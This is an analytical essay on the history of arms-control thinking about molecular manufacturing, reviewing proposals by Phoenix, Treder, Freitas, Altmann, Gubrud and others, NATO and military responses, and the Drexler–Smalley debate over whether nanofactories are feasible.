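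Phoenix and Treder gave thin evidence for their claim that trading partners rarely attack each other, citing a 1996 speech and an article about globalisation and democracy. Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1914 and still went to war. The United States and the Soviet Union traded very little during the Cold War and never fought each other directly. These cases suggest that trade is not enough to prevent war and that peace does not always require it, though they do not prove that trade has no effect.

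Self-sufficiency could also remove some reasons for war. Treder himself imagined industrial countries that no longer needed imported oil. A country that could make almost anything at home would have less to gain from seizing another country's factories, although it might still want more land or raw materials. Self-sufficiency could therefore make war more or less likely, and the Center did not try to measure the effect.

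### Freitas's case against a ban

Some critics wanted governments to stop the technology. The computer scientist Bill Joy called in 2000 for the world to give up several dangerous technologies, including nanotechnology, and Sean Howard proposed an "inner space" treaty in a 2002 article for the Acronym Institute. Freitas (2006) replied in *Molecular Manufacturing: Too Dangerous to Allow?* that a ban would make the world more dangerous. The essay appeared in the Center's series, according to the announcement, *New nanotechnology analysis* (2006).

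Freitas opposed a ban for two main reasons. He thought it would fail because somebody would continue the research, and that it would mostly slow down responsible groups working on defences. If dangerous machines then appeared, nobody would be ready to stop them.

He quoted an example from the law professor Glenn Reynolds. Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and German missiles later fell on London. The example is weak, because the missiles came almost 70 years later from a government weapons programme. A British ban on private experiments is also poor evidence of whether an international ban on nanofactories could work.

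Freitas proposed banning only the most dangerous systems, those that could survive and copy themselves in the wild, and regulating the rest according to risk. Governments already have different rules for fireworks, industrial explosives and nuclear weapons. One safer design would receive all its instructions from outside. Another would need an artificial ingredient to copy itself, which its owner would have to supply.

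None of this would stop a government from ordering weapons. Freitas quoted a 2004 paper in which Phoenix and Drexler recognised this and described weapons as a problem for arms control. He wrote much less in his essay about arms races than about self-copying machines.

His advice to speed up defensive work by responsible groups while slowing down "nations of concern" could even make an arms race worse, because those nations would see their rivals trying to get ahead. Drexler's plan for a leading force had the same weakness.

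### Who should control the factories?

Treder also opposed a ban, but thought that waiting to see what happened would lead to catastrophe. He thought nanofactories would almost certainly exist by 2020, leaving little time to prepare.

Phoenix had suggested in 2003 that the safest course might be a single international development programme. It would distribute nanofactories widely, with built-in limits on what they could make. People in poor countries could then produce basic goods such as water filters and mosquito nets. Phoenix thought that people denied these benefits would have a strong reason to steal or copy the technology.

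An international programme would be difficult to time. Phoenix estimated that a successful development programme in 2003 might cost billions of dollars, but that the price could fall within a decade to $100 million, which many countries and companies could afford. He also recognised that a government with a well-established programme of its own would be reluctant to join an international one.

In 2008, Phoenix and Treder described a more limited machine for civilian use. It would assemble only ready-made nanoblocks, and the makers of the blocks could leave out dangerous functions. These limits might work well against ordinary criminals, but a government with its own unrestricted nanofactory could ignore them.

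The Center also considered what kind of organisation should run the system. On Nanotechnology Now, Phoenix distinguished three sets of rules: one for security, which can involve force and secrecy; one for trade, which depends on honesty; and one for information, which people should be able to share freely. A single organisation would have trouble following all three. An agency responsible for preventing attacks, for example, would want to keep some designs secret even if they could help poor countries.

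Many of these questions appear in *Thirty Essential Studies*, the research programme that the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology proposed. It covers basic theory, technical capabilities, the first steps towards a factory, possible products, and policy. The Center wanted researchers to work on all five areas at once because it believed a crisis was approaching. In *Does 10% = Halfway?*, Treder wrote that the studies might take the world only halfway to a solution.

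The policy studies would have been hard to do well while experts still disagreed about whether nanofactories were possible. *Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, a later review by the funder Coefficient Giving, cites this disagreement as a reason to doubt how much policy research could achieve. Studies of basic feasibility would have been useful either way.

Phoenix also looked for ways to make rival governments trust one another. He suggested that citizens could monitor their own governments and share their findings with other countries, which might cause less resentment than foreign inspections. He and Treder later proposed an open research organisation that would give defensive technology to everyone. Both ideas would work best in democratic countries, and neither would reveal a well-hidden weapons programme.

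Phoenix identified only one apparently stable arrangement, in which a single power was strong enough to prevent anyone else from developing molecular manufacturing. He did not recommend it. Such a government would probably have to oppress civilians and cripple science and industry in other countries, and its almost unlimited power would invite corruption. Phoenix and Treder warned in 2008 that even a well-meant system of global control could become permanent and oppressive. An international programme with a monopoly on nanofactories would carry some of the same risk.

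By 2014, Phoenix had changed his mind about how development should begin. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), he now thought that an open community of hobbyists and academics would be safer than a government project. Progress would be more gradual, and any one country would be less likely to gain a dangerous lead. But many more people would learn how to build the machines, and he and Treder had argued in 2008 that, without adequate defences, as few groups as possible should try to acquire the most destructive weapons.

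Phoenix still believed that attack would be much easier than defence and that nuclear-style deterrence might not work. But he suggested that a private funder bring experts together to check his analysis, including whether a secret government project would be likely to lead to a devastating war.

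## What did Jürgen Altmann's arms-control studies conclude?

Altmann concluded that ordinary nanotechnology would probably produce several dangerous new weapons within 20 years, but would hardly change nuclear weapons themselves. He thought molecular manufacturing would be far more dangerous, mainly for reasons Gubrud had already given. But he did not know whether it was possible, and he designed his proposed treaty limits for weapons that could be built without it.

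### A funded study

Unlike the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, Altmann had research funding and long experience of arms control. He was a physicist at the University of Dortmund who had studied the technical side of disarmament, including laser weapons and missile defence, since 1985. In 1988 he founded a project on using automatic sensors to check that states kept to treaties.

The German Foundation for Peace Research funded Jürgen Altmann's work on nanotechnology. *Military Uses of Nanotechnology* (2004), an article in the journal Security Dialogue, presented the first results and singled out new biological weapons and tiny robots as special dangers to arms control and stability. Altmann and Gubrud had written a conference paper together in 2002 and published a second joint article, *Anticipating Military Nanotechnology*, in 2004. The foundation published Altmann's short report in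 2005, and the full study appeared as a book, *Military Nanotechnology* (Altmann 2006).

### What armed forces were paying for

Altmann began by surveying military research. In 2003, the US Department of Defense received $243 million of the $770 million in the national nanotechnology programme. He also sorted by hand the 313 programmes in the budget of DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. He found 36 that worked on nanotechnology directly and 51 more that might use it later.

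The 36 programmes cost $468 million, more than four times what DARPA officially counted as nanotechnology. Altmann warned that his figure was too high, because many of these programmes also did other work. The programmes included an atomic clock smaller than a cubic centimetre and computers built from single molecules. The US Army was also paying the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $50 million over five years to develop materials and sensors for a protective battle suit. None of the projects he described in the report was an attempt to build an assembler.

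Altmann found much less information about other countries. Britain's defence ministry had spent about £1.5 million on military nanotechnology in 2001. He found no reliable figures for Russia or China, so he assumed that each spent the same share of its military research budget on it as Britain did, about 0.1 per cent. This gave $2 million a year for Russia and $1 million for China. He put the total for all countries outside the United States at $30 million to $40 million, and concluded that the United States was probably spending four to ten times as much as the rest of the world combined.

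This ratio is largely guesswork, but one of Altmann's main policy conclusions depends on it. He wrote that the United States was probably in "a virtual arms race with itself" and could hold back for a considerable time without being overtaken. If Russia and China had each been hiding a $100 million-a-year programme, the rest of the world would have spent almost as much as the United States.

Altmann then listed 30 kinds of military application and roughly estimated when each might arrive. He expected small robots, autonomous vehicles and small satellites in 5 to 20 years, and firearms without metal parts in 5 to 10. He considered the military uses of molecular manufacturing separately.

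### Ten tests for a new weapon

Preventive arms control means agreeing on limits to a military technology before anyone deploys it. Altmann justified it with Cold War examples. Hydrogen bombs, long-range missiles and missiles with several warheads had each made the world more dangerous, and governments found it very hard to agree on reductions once they had them. Governments had also set limits early in other cases, such as the 1995 protocol against lasers designed to blind soldiers.

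The method has four steps. Researchers study the technology, work out how armed forces would use it, judge the results against a set of criteria, and design limits and ways to verify them. Altmann's ten criteria, which he credited to a 2001 article by Neuneck and Mölling, cover international law, military stability, and the protection of people, society and the environment.

The table applies them to small armed robots, using the problems Altmann described in his 2005 report.

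| Criterion | Problem with small armed robots |
|---|---|
| Arms-control treaties | A robot could kill like a landmine without meeting the legal definition of one |
| Laws of war | It could not reliably recognise civilians or soldiers trying to surrender |
| Weapons of mass destruction | None listed |
| Military stability | It could hide in enemy territory before a war, ready to strike |
| Arms races | Rivals would want the same weapon |
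| Proliferation | Small weapons are easy to pass on |
| Danger to people | It could enter a building and attack someone asleep |
| Environment | None listed |
| Society and politics | It could spy on people, and its owner would be hard to trace |
| Infrastructure | It could carry poison into an installation or damage vital parts |

Small armed robots fail eight of Altmann's ten tests. But the two tests for arms races and proliferation carry little weight because Altmann thought nearly every military use of nanotechnology would fail them. He acknowledged "a certain arbitrariness" in his ratings and had no formula for combining them.

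Altmann judged each possible limit by whether its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks and whether inspectors could verify it. He thought a ban on small robots would sacrifice little, because he expected them to have limited speed, range and payload, and larger robots could do most of the useful jobs better. More powerful computers could also make surprise attacks easier, but in a 2004 lecture, *Military Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, he called limits on them impractical because military and civilian computers would be so similar.

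### Little change to nuclear weapons, more danger to deterrence

In the summary of his book, Altmann wrote that "no marked change is expected concerning nuclear weapons". According to the 2005 report, nanotechnology would modestly improve the safety and fusing of warheads, and better computer models might allow new designs without test explosions. The one possible exception was a very small fusion bomb that needed no fission explosion to set it off. Altmann considered this speculative and gave no date for it. He feared that such a weapon would blur the line between nuclear and conventional war, so governments would be more willing to use it.

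This forecast covers the warheads themselves but not whether they would survive an attack. Altmann wrote that conventional weapons able to strike nuclear launchers and command centres would be strongly destabilising, and several of the systems on his list could contribute to such an attack.

Small satellites could ram other satellites or dock with them and tamper with their equipment. Their targets might include satellites that warn of a missile attack or carry orders to nuclear forces. The danger would be greatest if the attacking satellites were already in orbit. Satellites launched from the ground would need many minutes to reach low orbits and a few hours to reach the highest ones, which would give the victim some warning.

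Small robots could enter a country secretly before a war and wait beside important equipment. They would resemble the insect-sized saboteurs Gubrud had imagined, but Altmann did not think they would require assemblers. A country that found some of them would struggle to tell whether they were meant for spying or attack, so its nervous commanders might set their own machines to react very quickly.

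Altmann thought new chemical and biological weapons could undermine stability for a different reason. If an agent affected only people with a particular genetic pattern, a government might believe it could use the agent without harming its own population, and so be more tempted to use it.

Altmann did not estimate how likely any of these attacks were to succeed. He listed many possible defences, including sieves with molecule-sized pores and guard robots, and admitted that nobody knew how well they would work. He then predicted that pre-emptive attack would remain important because there was no sign that defence would dominate. This argument is weak because, by his own account, there was no good evidence that attack would dominate either.

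### Molecular manufacturing as a separate danger

In the 2004 lecture, Altmann dealt with molecular manufacturing in one bracketed sentence. He wrote that it "would entail much higher dangers mainly by a race in autonomous military production", and added that there would be pressure for pre-emptive attack.

Altmann went a little further in the book's summary, writing that armaments could grow exponentially, with weapons of every size for selective attacks or mass destruction. He also included superhuman AI in the concept of molecular nanotechnology and warned that "even human control would be at risk". But he called the whole scenario "still hypothetical".

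In his 2005 report, Altmann was cautious about whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. He noted that most scientists had ignored the idea. A few had called it impossible or very distant, but only in magazines, and he knew of no peer-reviewed paper that criticised the basic concept. He concluded that it did not obviously contradict the laws of nature and that people should take it seriously as a possibility.

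The lack of a formal refutation is a reasonable basis for further study, but it is not evidence that molecular manufacturing would work, since scientists seldom write formal refutations of ideas they do not take seriously. Altmann seems to have understood this. The report says no more about molecular manufacturing "for reasons of space", and the book gives it about 20 of its 240 pages and recommends studying whether it is feasible.

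Altmann referred readers to Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* for the effects of molecular manufacturing on international security. He called Drexler's and the Foresight Institute's comments on arms control short and superficial, and was not convinced by Howard's proposed "inner space" treaty. The production race and the pressure to strike first are central to Gubrud's paper. Altmann added no calculations in either the lecture or the report, so he was not an independent source for the claim that self-copying factories would start a war.

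Altmann did apply similar reasoning to weapons that could not copy themselves. If armed robots from two countries faced each other at close range, each side would have a strong reason to fire quickly, and a mistaken warning or misread movement could start a battle. Gubrud had made the same argument about rival forces mixed together at sea and in orbit, and Altmann probably owed something to him here too, although in Altmann's version the danger did not depend on how fast a factory could double.

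### Limits that an inspector could measure

Altmann proposed limits in seven areas. Most would apply from the development stage, before there were any finished weapons to give up.

| Area | Proposed limit | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | None smaller than 3–5 cm that can work on their own | Inspections with magnifying equipment |
| Conventional weapons | No firearms or ammunition without metal, and no missiles smaller than 20–50 cm | Inspections |
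| Body implants and enhancement | Ten-year moratorium on non-medical uses | Access to medical records, if necessary |
| Armed vehicles without crews | No reusable ones | Inspections and observation from a distance |
| Small robots | None smaller than 20–50 cm, with a few exceptions | Inspections with microscopes |
| Space weapons | Complete ban | Radar, telescopes and inspections before launch |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Existing bans to cover tiny artificial machines too | Existing chemical inspections and new biological ones |

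Altmann based these limits on what an inspector could see, such as a robot's length, because an inspector can't tell from the outside how its computer was made or how much it decides for itself. He included remotely controlled vehicles because their owners could secretly switch them to autonomous operation later.

Altmann chose the size limits so that governments would have to give up very little. The uncrewed weapons already in service were more than a metre long, and portable anti-aircraft missiles were about 1.5 metres long. The ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would have been harder to accept, because the United States had already begun arming its Predator drones with missiles and would have had to remove them.

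Altmann exempted cruise missiles, which many armed forces already had, by limiting the ban to reusable vehicles. This would also have exempted single-use attack drones, except those smaller than 20 to 50 centimetres, which his other limits would have covered.

Altmann's limit on small robots would have applied to civilians as well, with exceptions for exploring other planets and dangerous buildings, inspecting narrow pipes, and surgery. Even toy robots would have had to be at least about 20 centimetres long. This was a lot to ask of companies and hobbyists, since the weapons it was meant to prevent did not yet exist.

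If governments refused to ban armed uncrewed vehicles, Altmann wanted a person to make every decision to fire. He accepted that inspectors could not check this in advance, because an owner could easily change the software. He pointed out that most of the laws of war have the same weakness, but that investigators can still judge afterwards whether someone has broken them.

None of the seven limits covers a nanofactory. The limit on small robots would prohibit free-moving assemblers, and the wider chemical weapons ban would cover machines that damage living cells, but a factory stays in one place and can be any size. A country could obey every rule until a crisis began and then produce the forbidden weapons in large numbers. Altmann's proposals would therefore do little to stop the race in autonomous production that he feared most.

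### How reviewers received the book

Matthew Sharp of the University of Chicago gave Altmann's *Military Nanotechnology* (2006) a favourable but unenthusiastic review in the newsletter of the American Physical Society's Forum on Physics & Society. He praised its clear framework and its suggestions for verification, and called it a reference work for policymakers "but not a pleasure read".

Sharp also wrote that Altmann largely ignored ethical and legal concerns. This is hard to reconcile with Altmann's criteria, which include the laws of war, as Sharp noted in the summary. Sharp's account of the sensors is more useful. If very small sensors let an attacker find so many targets that the victim could not hit back, both sides would have more reason to strike first. The same problem of second-strike capability could therefore arise without self-copying factories.

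Sharp recognised that many readers would think it impossible to develop the good uses of nanotechnology without the bad ones. Sharp answered in the review that scientists had won large budgets by promising useful products, so they also had to take responsibility for the harmful ones. This is a fair point about scientists' duties, but it does not show that governments could separate the good uses from the bad.

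Treder (2007) reviewed Altmann's book for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in *Nanotechnology at War*. In a passage that the Foresight Institute quoted on its website, he called the book "deeply researched and carefully worded" and wrote that nanotechnology could trigger an arms race and gravely threaten international stability. Christine, who signed the Foresight post, *Nanotechnology in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also quoted a favourable review by Foresight analyst James Lewis, but complained that the book's account of molecular nanotechnology was "very seriously out of date".

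The post did not explain this complaint, which may refer to assemblers. Altmann's summary describes universal assemblers and self-replicating robots, while Drexler and Phoenix had moved on to nanofactories. The change matters for arms control because Altmann's size limits would cover a standalone assembler but not a nanofactory.

### What Altmann thought later

Altmann returned to the subject in a lecture, *Revolutionary Technologies and International Security* (Altmann, 2013). By then, an American company had built a flying robot for DARPA that his proposed treaty would have prohibited. The robot had a wingspan of 16 centimetres, weighed 19 grams, carried a video camera and could fly for 11 minutes.

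He still thought inspectors could check a complete ban on small robots, but not a limit on their number. Inspectors could show that a country had broken a ban by finding one robot, but to check a limit they would have to count them all. His example limited the United States, Russia and China to 150,000 armed robots each, all between half a millimetre and two centimetres long. A country that obeyed this limit could still send 375 robots to each of 400 nuclear sites, so a numerical limit would do little to protect a nuclear deterrent.

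Altmann told the audience that self-replicating robots and human-level AI were "too speculative at the moment" but would bring unprecedented dangers if they were possible. He was more concerned about 3-D printers and machines that make DNA. Small groups could use them to make weapons in ordinary buildings, so inspectors would need the right to go anywhere at any time.

Altmann doubted that armed forces would accept this. If they refused, he thought governments could only allow unregulated arms races or give a more democratic United Nations the sole right to use force. Like Gubrud, he said little about how rival governments would come to accept such a system.

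In another lecture in January 2017, *New Military Technology, International Security and Preventive Arms Control* (Altmann 2017), Altmann was less pessimistic about the near future. He said that traditional inspections could work for two more decades if governments wanted them to. Autonomous weapons now came first on his list of urgent problems, which also included cyber weapons and very fast missiles but not self-copying factories.

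The lecture also included Gubrud's proposal for checking whether a person had ordered an attack. Each weapon would record its sensor data and the commands it received, and a code would reveal any later changes to these records. Investigators could ask for the records after a suspicious attack. This might discourage cheating, but it would not prevent a surprise attack by a government that no longer cared about the treaty.

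In 2017, Altmann also checked his earlier forecasts. About a third of the arrival dates he had predicted were roughly right, and he postponed the rest by five to ten years. He did not change his assessment of which applications were most dangerous. By then, the military share of the US nanotechnology programme had fallen from about 30 per cent in 2008 to about 10 per cent, which suggests that the Pentagon did not see itself in a race for nanotechnology as such.

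Later events have made several of his proposals outdated. In 2023 Russia withdrew from the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which he had wanted to extend to robots. Russia and Ukraine have also used huge numbers of armed drones, many of them less than half a metre across. A ban on small armed robots would now require governments to give up weapons they rely on, which preventive arms control was supposed to avoid.

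## How did disarmament writers and military institutions respond?

Gubrud's claim about deterrence barely reached the people who negotiate treaties or plan for war. Disarmament writers mostly feared that nanotechnology would produce new weapons of mass destruction, and the few military writers who discussed nanotechnology did not address nuclear retaliation. A 2005 draft report for the NATO Parliamentary Assembly quoted Gubrud on deterrence, but its author doubted that the technology would work.

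### A treaty for inner space

Sean Howard edited Disarmament Diplomacy, the journal of the Acronym Institute. In *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, Howard (2002) proposed an "Inner Space Treaty" modelled on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans weapons of mass destruction from orbit. He used "inner space" to mean the world of atoms and molecules.

Howard thought it was hard to rule out someone deliberately releasing destructive self-copying machines. But he worried more about terrorists than about rival states, and he expected the first problems to come from improved chemical and biological weapons. He relied heavily on Bill Joy's warnings, did not cite Gubrud, and did not ask whether a nuclear deterrent would survive. He came closest to Gubrud's subject when he suggested that the US military's enthusiasm for nanotechnology might encourage its adversaries to develop weapons of their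 own.

Howard sketched two versions of the treaty. The first would let every country explore and engineer inner space, but "exclusively for peaceful purposes" and under inspection. The second would ban nanotechnology altogether and treat inner space as a wilderness. He argued that nobody could combine the two, because the first is based on the idea that the danger lies in how people use the technology, and the second on the idea that it lies in the technology itself.

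The first version would in principle forbid a country to make any weapons in a nanofactory, so it would cover Gubrud's arms race. But much would depend on the word "peaceful", which the United States has long taken to mean "non-aggressive" in space law. That reading allows military satellites and could equally allow stockpiles of defensive robots. The second version would be even harder to apply, since ordinary computer chips already have parts small enough to count as nanotechnology.

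Altmann objected that the model did not fit because only a handful of governments could reach orbit in 1967, whereas companies and individuals manipulate molecules every day. Howard recognised much of this difficulty himself. He asked how inspectors could monitor commercial laboratories without exposing trade secrets, and who would decide whether research was defensive or offensive.

He still wanted governments to start talking, because clear evidence of danger might come too late. In 1939 the physicist Niels Bohr thought nobody could build an atomic bomb without turning the United States into "one huge factory". The United States built one by 1945, after an enormous industrial effort. This example is a good reason not to rely on experts' doubts, though it does not make any particular doubtful weapon more likely to work.

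### A rival link to nuclear weapons

André Gsponer, director of a Geneva institute that studies disarmament, replied in the same journal two issues later with *From the Lab to the Battlefield?* (Gsponer 2002). He supported Howard's call for talks but thought the most important effects would be on nuclear weapons themselves. He doubted that self-copying robots would ever be feasible and did not discuss their long-term effects.

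He pointed out that nuclear weapons laboratories had pioneered very small machines, and that better materials and components could make existing warheads safer, smaller and easier to use in new roles. He also feared very small fusion weapons, which Altmann later considered speculative. Governments might find these weapons acceptable on the battlefield because they would produce little fallout. Governments could also develop them without breaking the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions but not laboratory research.

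Gubrud had argued that nuclear weapons would lose their power to deter because an enemy could destroy or block them. In Gsponer's account, retaliatory forces would be as secure as before, but leaders would be less reluctant to use nuclear weapons first. A small war could then become a nuclear one even if neither side could disarm the other.

The two dangers call for different treaties. The danger Gsponer described involves a few governments and laboratories whose locations are well known, so the obvious remedy is to limit new types of warhead and the research behind them. Gubrud was concerned with how many weapons any country with nanofactories could build, and limiting that would require inspectors to watch factories and arsenals worldwide. Gsponer nevertheless favoured an Inner Space Treaty that would ban all military nanotechnology. This ban is broader than his evidence requires, and it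 would also cover the improved locks and other parts that he thought made warheads safer.

His forecast was too early. He expected controlled fusion explosions in the laboratory within 10 to 15 years, but it took until December 2022 for American researchers to get more energy from such an experiment than their lasers delivered. Their equipment fills a building the size of three football fields, and there is no public sign that any government has turned the technique into a weapon.

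Gsponer's most useful point was that a treaty should cover all reasonable long-term applications, including some that might fail. He based this on the history of missile defence. For more than 30 years, he wrote, arms controllers had assumed that nobody would build a national shield because it would never work well enough, but then the United States set out to build one. The same reasoning supports preparing for a race to build nanofactories, since governments could start racing before anybody knew whether the factories would work.

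### Four official and military texts

*After Globalization* (Gilmartin, 2001) summarised five workshops on future threats that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, held in 2000. The German politician Lothar Ibrügger (2005) surveyed civilian and military risks in *The Security Implications of Nanotechnology*, a draft for the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together legislators from the alliance's member countries.

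American officers wrote the other two texts. Vandermolen's article appeared in *Air & Space Power Journal* in 2006. *Next Generation Nanotechnology Assembly Fabrication Methods*, Jovene's 2008 research paper for the Air War College, forecast how manufacturing at very small scales would develop.

| Text | Molecular manufacturing | Nuclear stability | Main recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmartin | Absent | A major concern, for other reasons | None, because the workshops only assessed threats |
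| Ibrügger | Revolutionary if possible, but doubtful | One paragraph on Gubrud's claim | More research, parliamentary debate and stronger existing treaties |
| Vandermolen | Achievable, perhaps in 10 to 50 years | Absent | An international programme to build and share restricted nanofactories |
| Jovene | A passing reference to science fiction | Absent | Closer monitoring of research |

**The Livermore workshops** brought together people from the weapons laboratories, the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the State Department. The organisers asked them for their "worst nightmares" for 2015 to 2020, and they identified 45 threats. Three of the main conclusions concerned a terrorist nuclear bomb, a limited nuclear war and a major nuclear war. Gilmartin compared the growing number of nuclear rivals to the web of alliances before the First World War and called the system "inherently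 unstable".

Gilmartin also reported that American superiority in conventional weapons was encouraging weaker countries to acquire nuclear ones. Gubrud had predicted the same response to a country that led in nanotechnology. But Gilmartin mentioned nanotechnology in only one sentence of his paper, where he remarked that it would blur the boundary between biology and other technologies.

The workshops considered the years by which Treder later thought nanofactories would almost certainly exist. The summary gives only the main conclusions, so someone may have raised the possibility without persuading the others. Still, self-copying factories were not a leading concern for a well-informed group asked to imagine the worst.

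The NATO draft came closest to the argument about deterrence. Ibrügger quoted Gubrud's view that rivals armed with nanotechnology could not maintain "a stable armed peace". He also quoted Admiral Jeremiah's comparison of the technology with nuclear weapons, and Altmann's warning that the first country to use self-copying production might gain "a runaway advantage, with ensuing world dominance".

Just before Gubrud's claim, Ibrügger quoted a 1989 prediction by Scott Pace of RAND. Pace thought nanotechnology could make missiles so accurate that ordinary explosives would destroy targets that had previously required nuclear weapons. Ibrügger wrote that Gubrud went "even further", but the two predictions conflict. Pace expected new weapons to take over part of the deterrent role of nuclear weapons, as Umbrello and Baum later hoped, while Gubrud expected deterrence to fail. The draft does not explain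 how an attacker would find submarines or stop retaliatory missiles, so legislators received Gubrud's conclusion without most of the reasoning behind it.

Ibrügger's September version was more sceptical than his April 2005 draft. He added that the feasibility of molecular nanotechnology was "still highly questionable" and called Gsponer's new nuclear weapons "purely hypothetical at present". He also put more emphasis on applying and amending existing treaties before considering new ones. In both versions he credits Howard with calling chemical and biological warfare the "real nano goo", but Howard was quoting an editor at Scientific American whom he was criticising.

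The Assembly's science committee discussed the draft in Copenhagen that November. According to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Summary of the meeting of the Science and Technology Committee* (2005), members watched a documentary and heard a talk by Altmann. When a Spanish member asked how close self-copying robots were, Altmann replied that the prospect was "quite remote" and that modified viruses were a nearer danger. The summary records no discussion of deterrence and no vote on Ibrügger's draft, although at the same meeting the committee unanimously adopted a resolution on the security of Russian weapons materials.

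Of the four, only **Vandermolen** thought the United States should start preparing for molecular manufacturing at once. He argued that something like it must be possible because nature already turns dirt, water and sunlight into timber. Trees do show that molecular machinery can make useful materials, but they take decades to grow, so they are weak evidence that a factory could produce weapons quickly.

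Vandermolen expected arms build-ups to take weeks or months, much longer than Gubrud's single day. He wrote that a country with the technology could "promptly and easily overwhelm" any enemy without it, but he did not consider what would happen if that enemy had nuclear weapons. In a note he accepted that matching stockpiles of conventional weapons might stabilise some rivalries, but he thought it naive to count on this.

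He rejected a ban because a nanofactory would need none of the special materials that let inspectors detect nuclear weapons from a distance. He also opposed a purely American programme, which might fall behind international research and would cause resentment if it succeeded. He wanted an international organisation to carry out the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's plan to develop and share restricted nanofactories, which he thought should destroy themselves if anyone tampered with them.

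The plan depends on finishing before any competitor, so, like Freitas's advice, it could speed up rival programmes. Vandermolen also admitted that keeping an international project secure would be "horrendously difficult".

He cites Drexler, Phoenix and the Center several times in his notes, but never Gubrud or Altmann. This helps to explain why he wrote about fast arms races but not second-strike forces, since the Center had written much more about arms races.

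**Jovene**, a lieutenant colonel in the US Air Force, began by quoting Drexler on the "great dangers" of abusing nanotechnology, but his subject was self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to position each one. He thought that chip makers would master it as older methods reached their limits, and that others would then use it in ways that could threaten the United States by about 2025. His most serious examples involved engineered diseases.

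Jovene wanted Air Force laboratories to follow the research, intelligence analysts to watch foreign programmes, and an international body to monitor new technologies. These measures might have given some warning of progress towards nanofactories, but he did not propose them for that purpose.

### Why no treaty or doctrine followed

Supporters of controls did not agree on what governments should limit. Gubrud wanted to limit arsenals, Altmann wanted to ban small robots and several other weapons, and Vandermolen wanted to control the factories. Howard had drafted one treaty that would permit nanotechnology and another that would abolish it.

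Howard also saw no realistic chance of early negotiations, either in the Conference on Disarmament, the main forum for negotiating arms treaties, or anywhere else. The Conference had carried an agenda item on new weapons of mass destruction since 1978, but Howard noted that the item had been dormant ever since and that the Conference was deadlocked. Even the established nuclear treaties were in trouble, and the 2005 conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without any substantive agreement.

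Governments had agreed to early limits on other technologies, but usually ones they could already recognise. The Outer Space Treaty came ten years after the first satellite, and the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers covered one kind of weapon that armed forces could plainly build. Nobody had built a nanofactory, and the research that might lead to one overlapped with medicine, computing and ordinary chemistry. A government that restricted this research would have risked its share of a new industry to prevent a danger that most scientists doubted.

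Military planners faced a similar obstacle in writing doctrine, because they could do little to plan for a weapon that might arrive in 10 years, in 50 or never. Vandermolen and Jovene wrote their papers as individual officers, and Jovene's carries a disclaimer that it is not official policy.

Later writers on arms control addressed the more immediate risks. The book chapter *Anticipating the biological proliferation threat of nanotechnology* (2013) covers biological weapons and the treaties against them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nanotechnology Fact Sheet* (2023) links nanotechnology to nuclear weapons through better materials and sensors, a view much closer to Gsponer's than to Gubrud's.

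None of these responses rebuts Gubrud. Ibrügger questioned the technology without examining the strategy, and the officials and officers who ignored Gubrud's argument about deterrence gave no reasons for rejecting it. Their silence is evidence of their priorities, and perhaps of how few had read the paper.

The least expensive response would have been to study whether molecular manufacturing was possible, as RAND had suggested in 1995. The US Congress came close to ordering such a study in 2003. According to Ibrügger, the House version of a nanotechnology bill called for an assessment of molecular manufacturing, including the main technical barriers and, if possible, a timetable. The study in the final law covered only "molecular self-assembly", a more modest goal.

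## Is molecular manufacturing feasible, and how did the forecasts fare?

Nobody has built a nanofactory, and scientists still disagree about whether anyone could. Researchers can now mechanically attach carbon atoms to chosen spots on a silicon surface, but only a few at a time, and far too slowly and unreliably for a factory. Every unconditional forecast that a nanofactory would be working by a date now past was wrong.

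If molecular manufacturing is chemically impossible, or works for only a few materials, most of Gubrud's argument about arms races and first strikes does not apply.

### Drexler's case for mechanical chemistry

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains the best-known public argument about feasibility, an exchange of letters between Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley.

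Drexler argued that holding a reactive molecule in position would prevent most side reactions, because the molecule would meet only its intended partner. He said this would also speed up the intended reaction, because the two molecules would collide in the best position more than a trillion times a second. He used transition-state theory, a standard way to calculate reaction rates, to predict a million or more steps a second, with the reliability of computer switches.

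Drexler also pointed to living cells, where ribosomes build proteins by joining amino acids in a programmed order. A bacterial ribosome adds about 20 amino acids a second and makes roughly one mistake per several thousand amino acids. Molecular machines can therefore build other molecular machines to a plan. But Drexler's fabricator would work about 50,000 times faster, without water, and with much stiffer materials, so ribosomes are only partial evidence that it is feasible.

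### Smalley's objections

Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. He was also a leading advocate of government spending on nanotechnology, and he told Drexler that *Engines of Creation* had got him interested in the field. But in September 2001, Scientific American published his article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. According to its subtitle, "the simple answer" to how soon Drexler's tiny robots would arrive was "never".

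He had two main objections. A robot would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit around the site. They would also be too sticky, because an atom might bond to a finger and stay attached.

Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without them, because the bonds between a molecule's atoms already hold those atoms. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do this, but said that enzymes work only in water, and that a water-based machine could not make steel, silicon crystals or most of the other materials modern industry relies on.

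Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes and would work more like an ordinary factory, with conveyors and computer-controlled arms. Smalley thought this ignored the problem. He wrote that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He expected the list of reliable reactions to be "very, very short".

Smalley overstated the point about water. The US National Academy of Sciences later noted that some enzymes tolerate extreme temperatures and pressures, and that the protein complex responsible for releasing oxygen in photosynthesis does not work in ordinary watery surroundings. Smalley's last objection was much stronger. By the end of the exchange, he and Drexler were disagreeing about how many reactions a machine could control and how reliably, and neither had the experiments to settle it.

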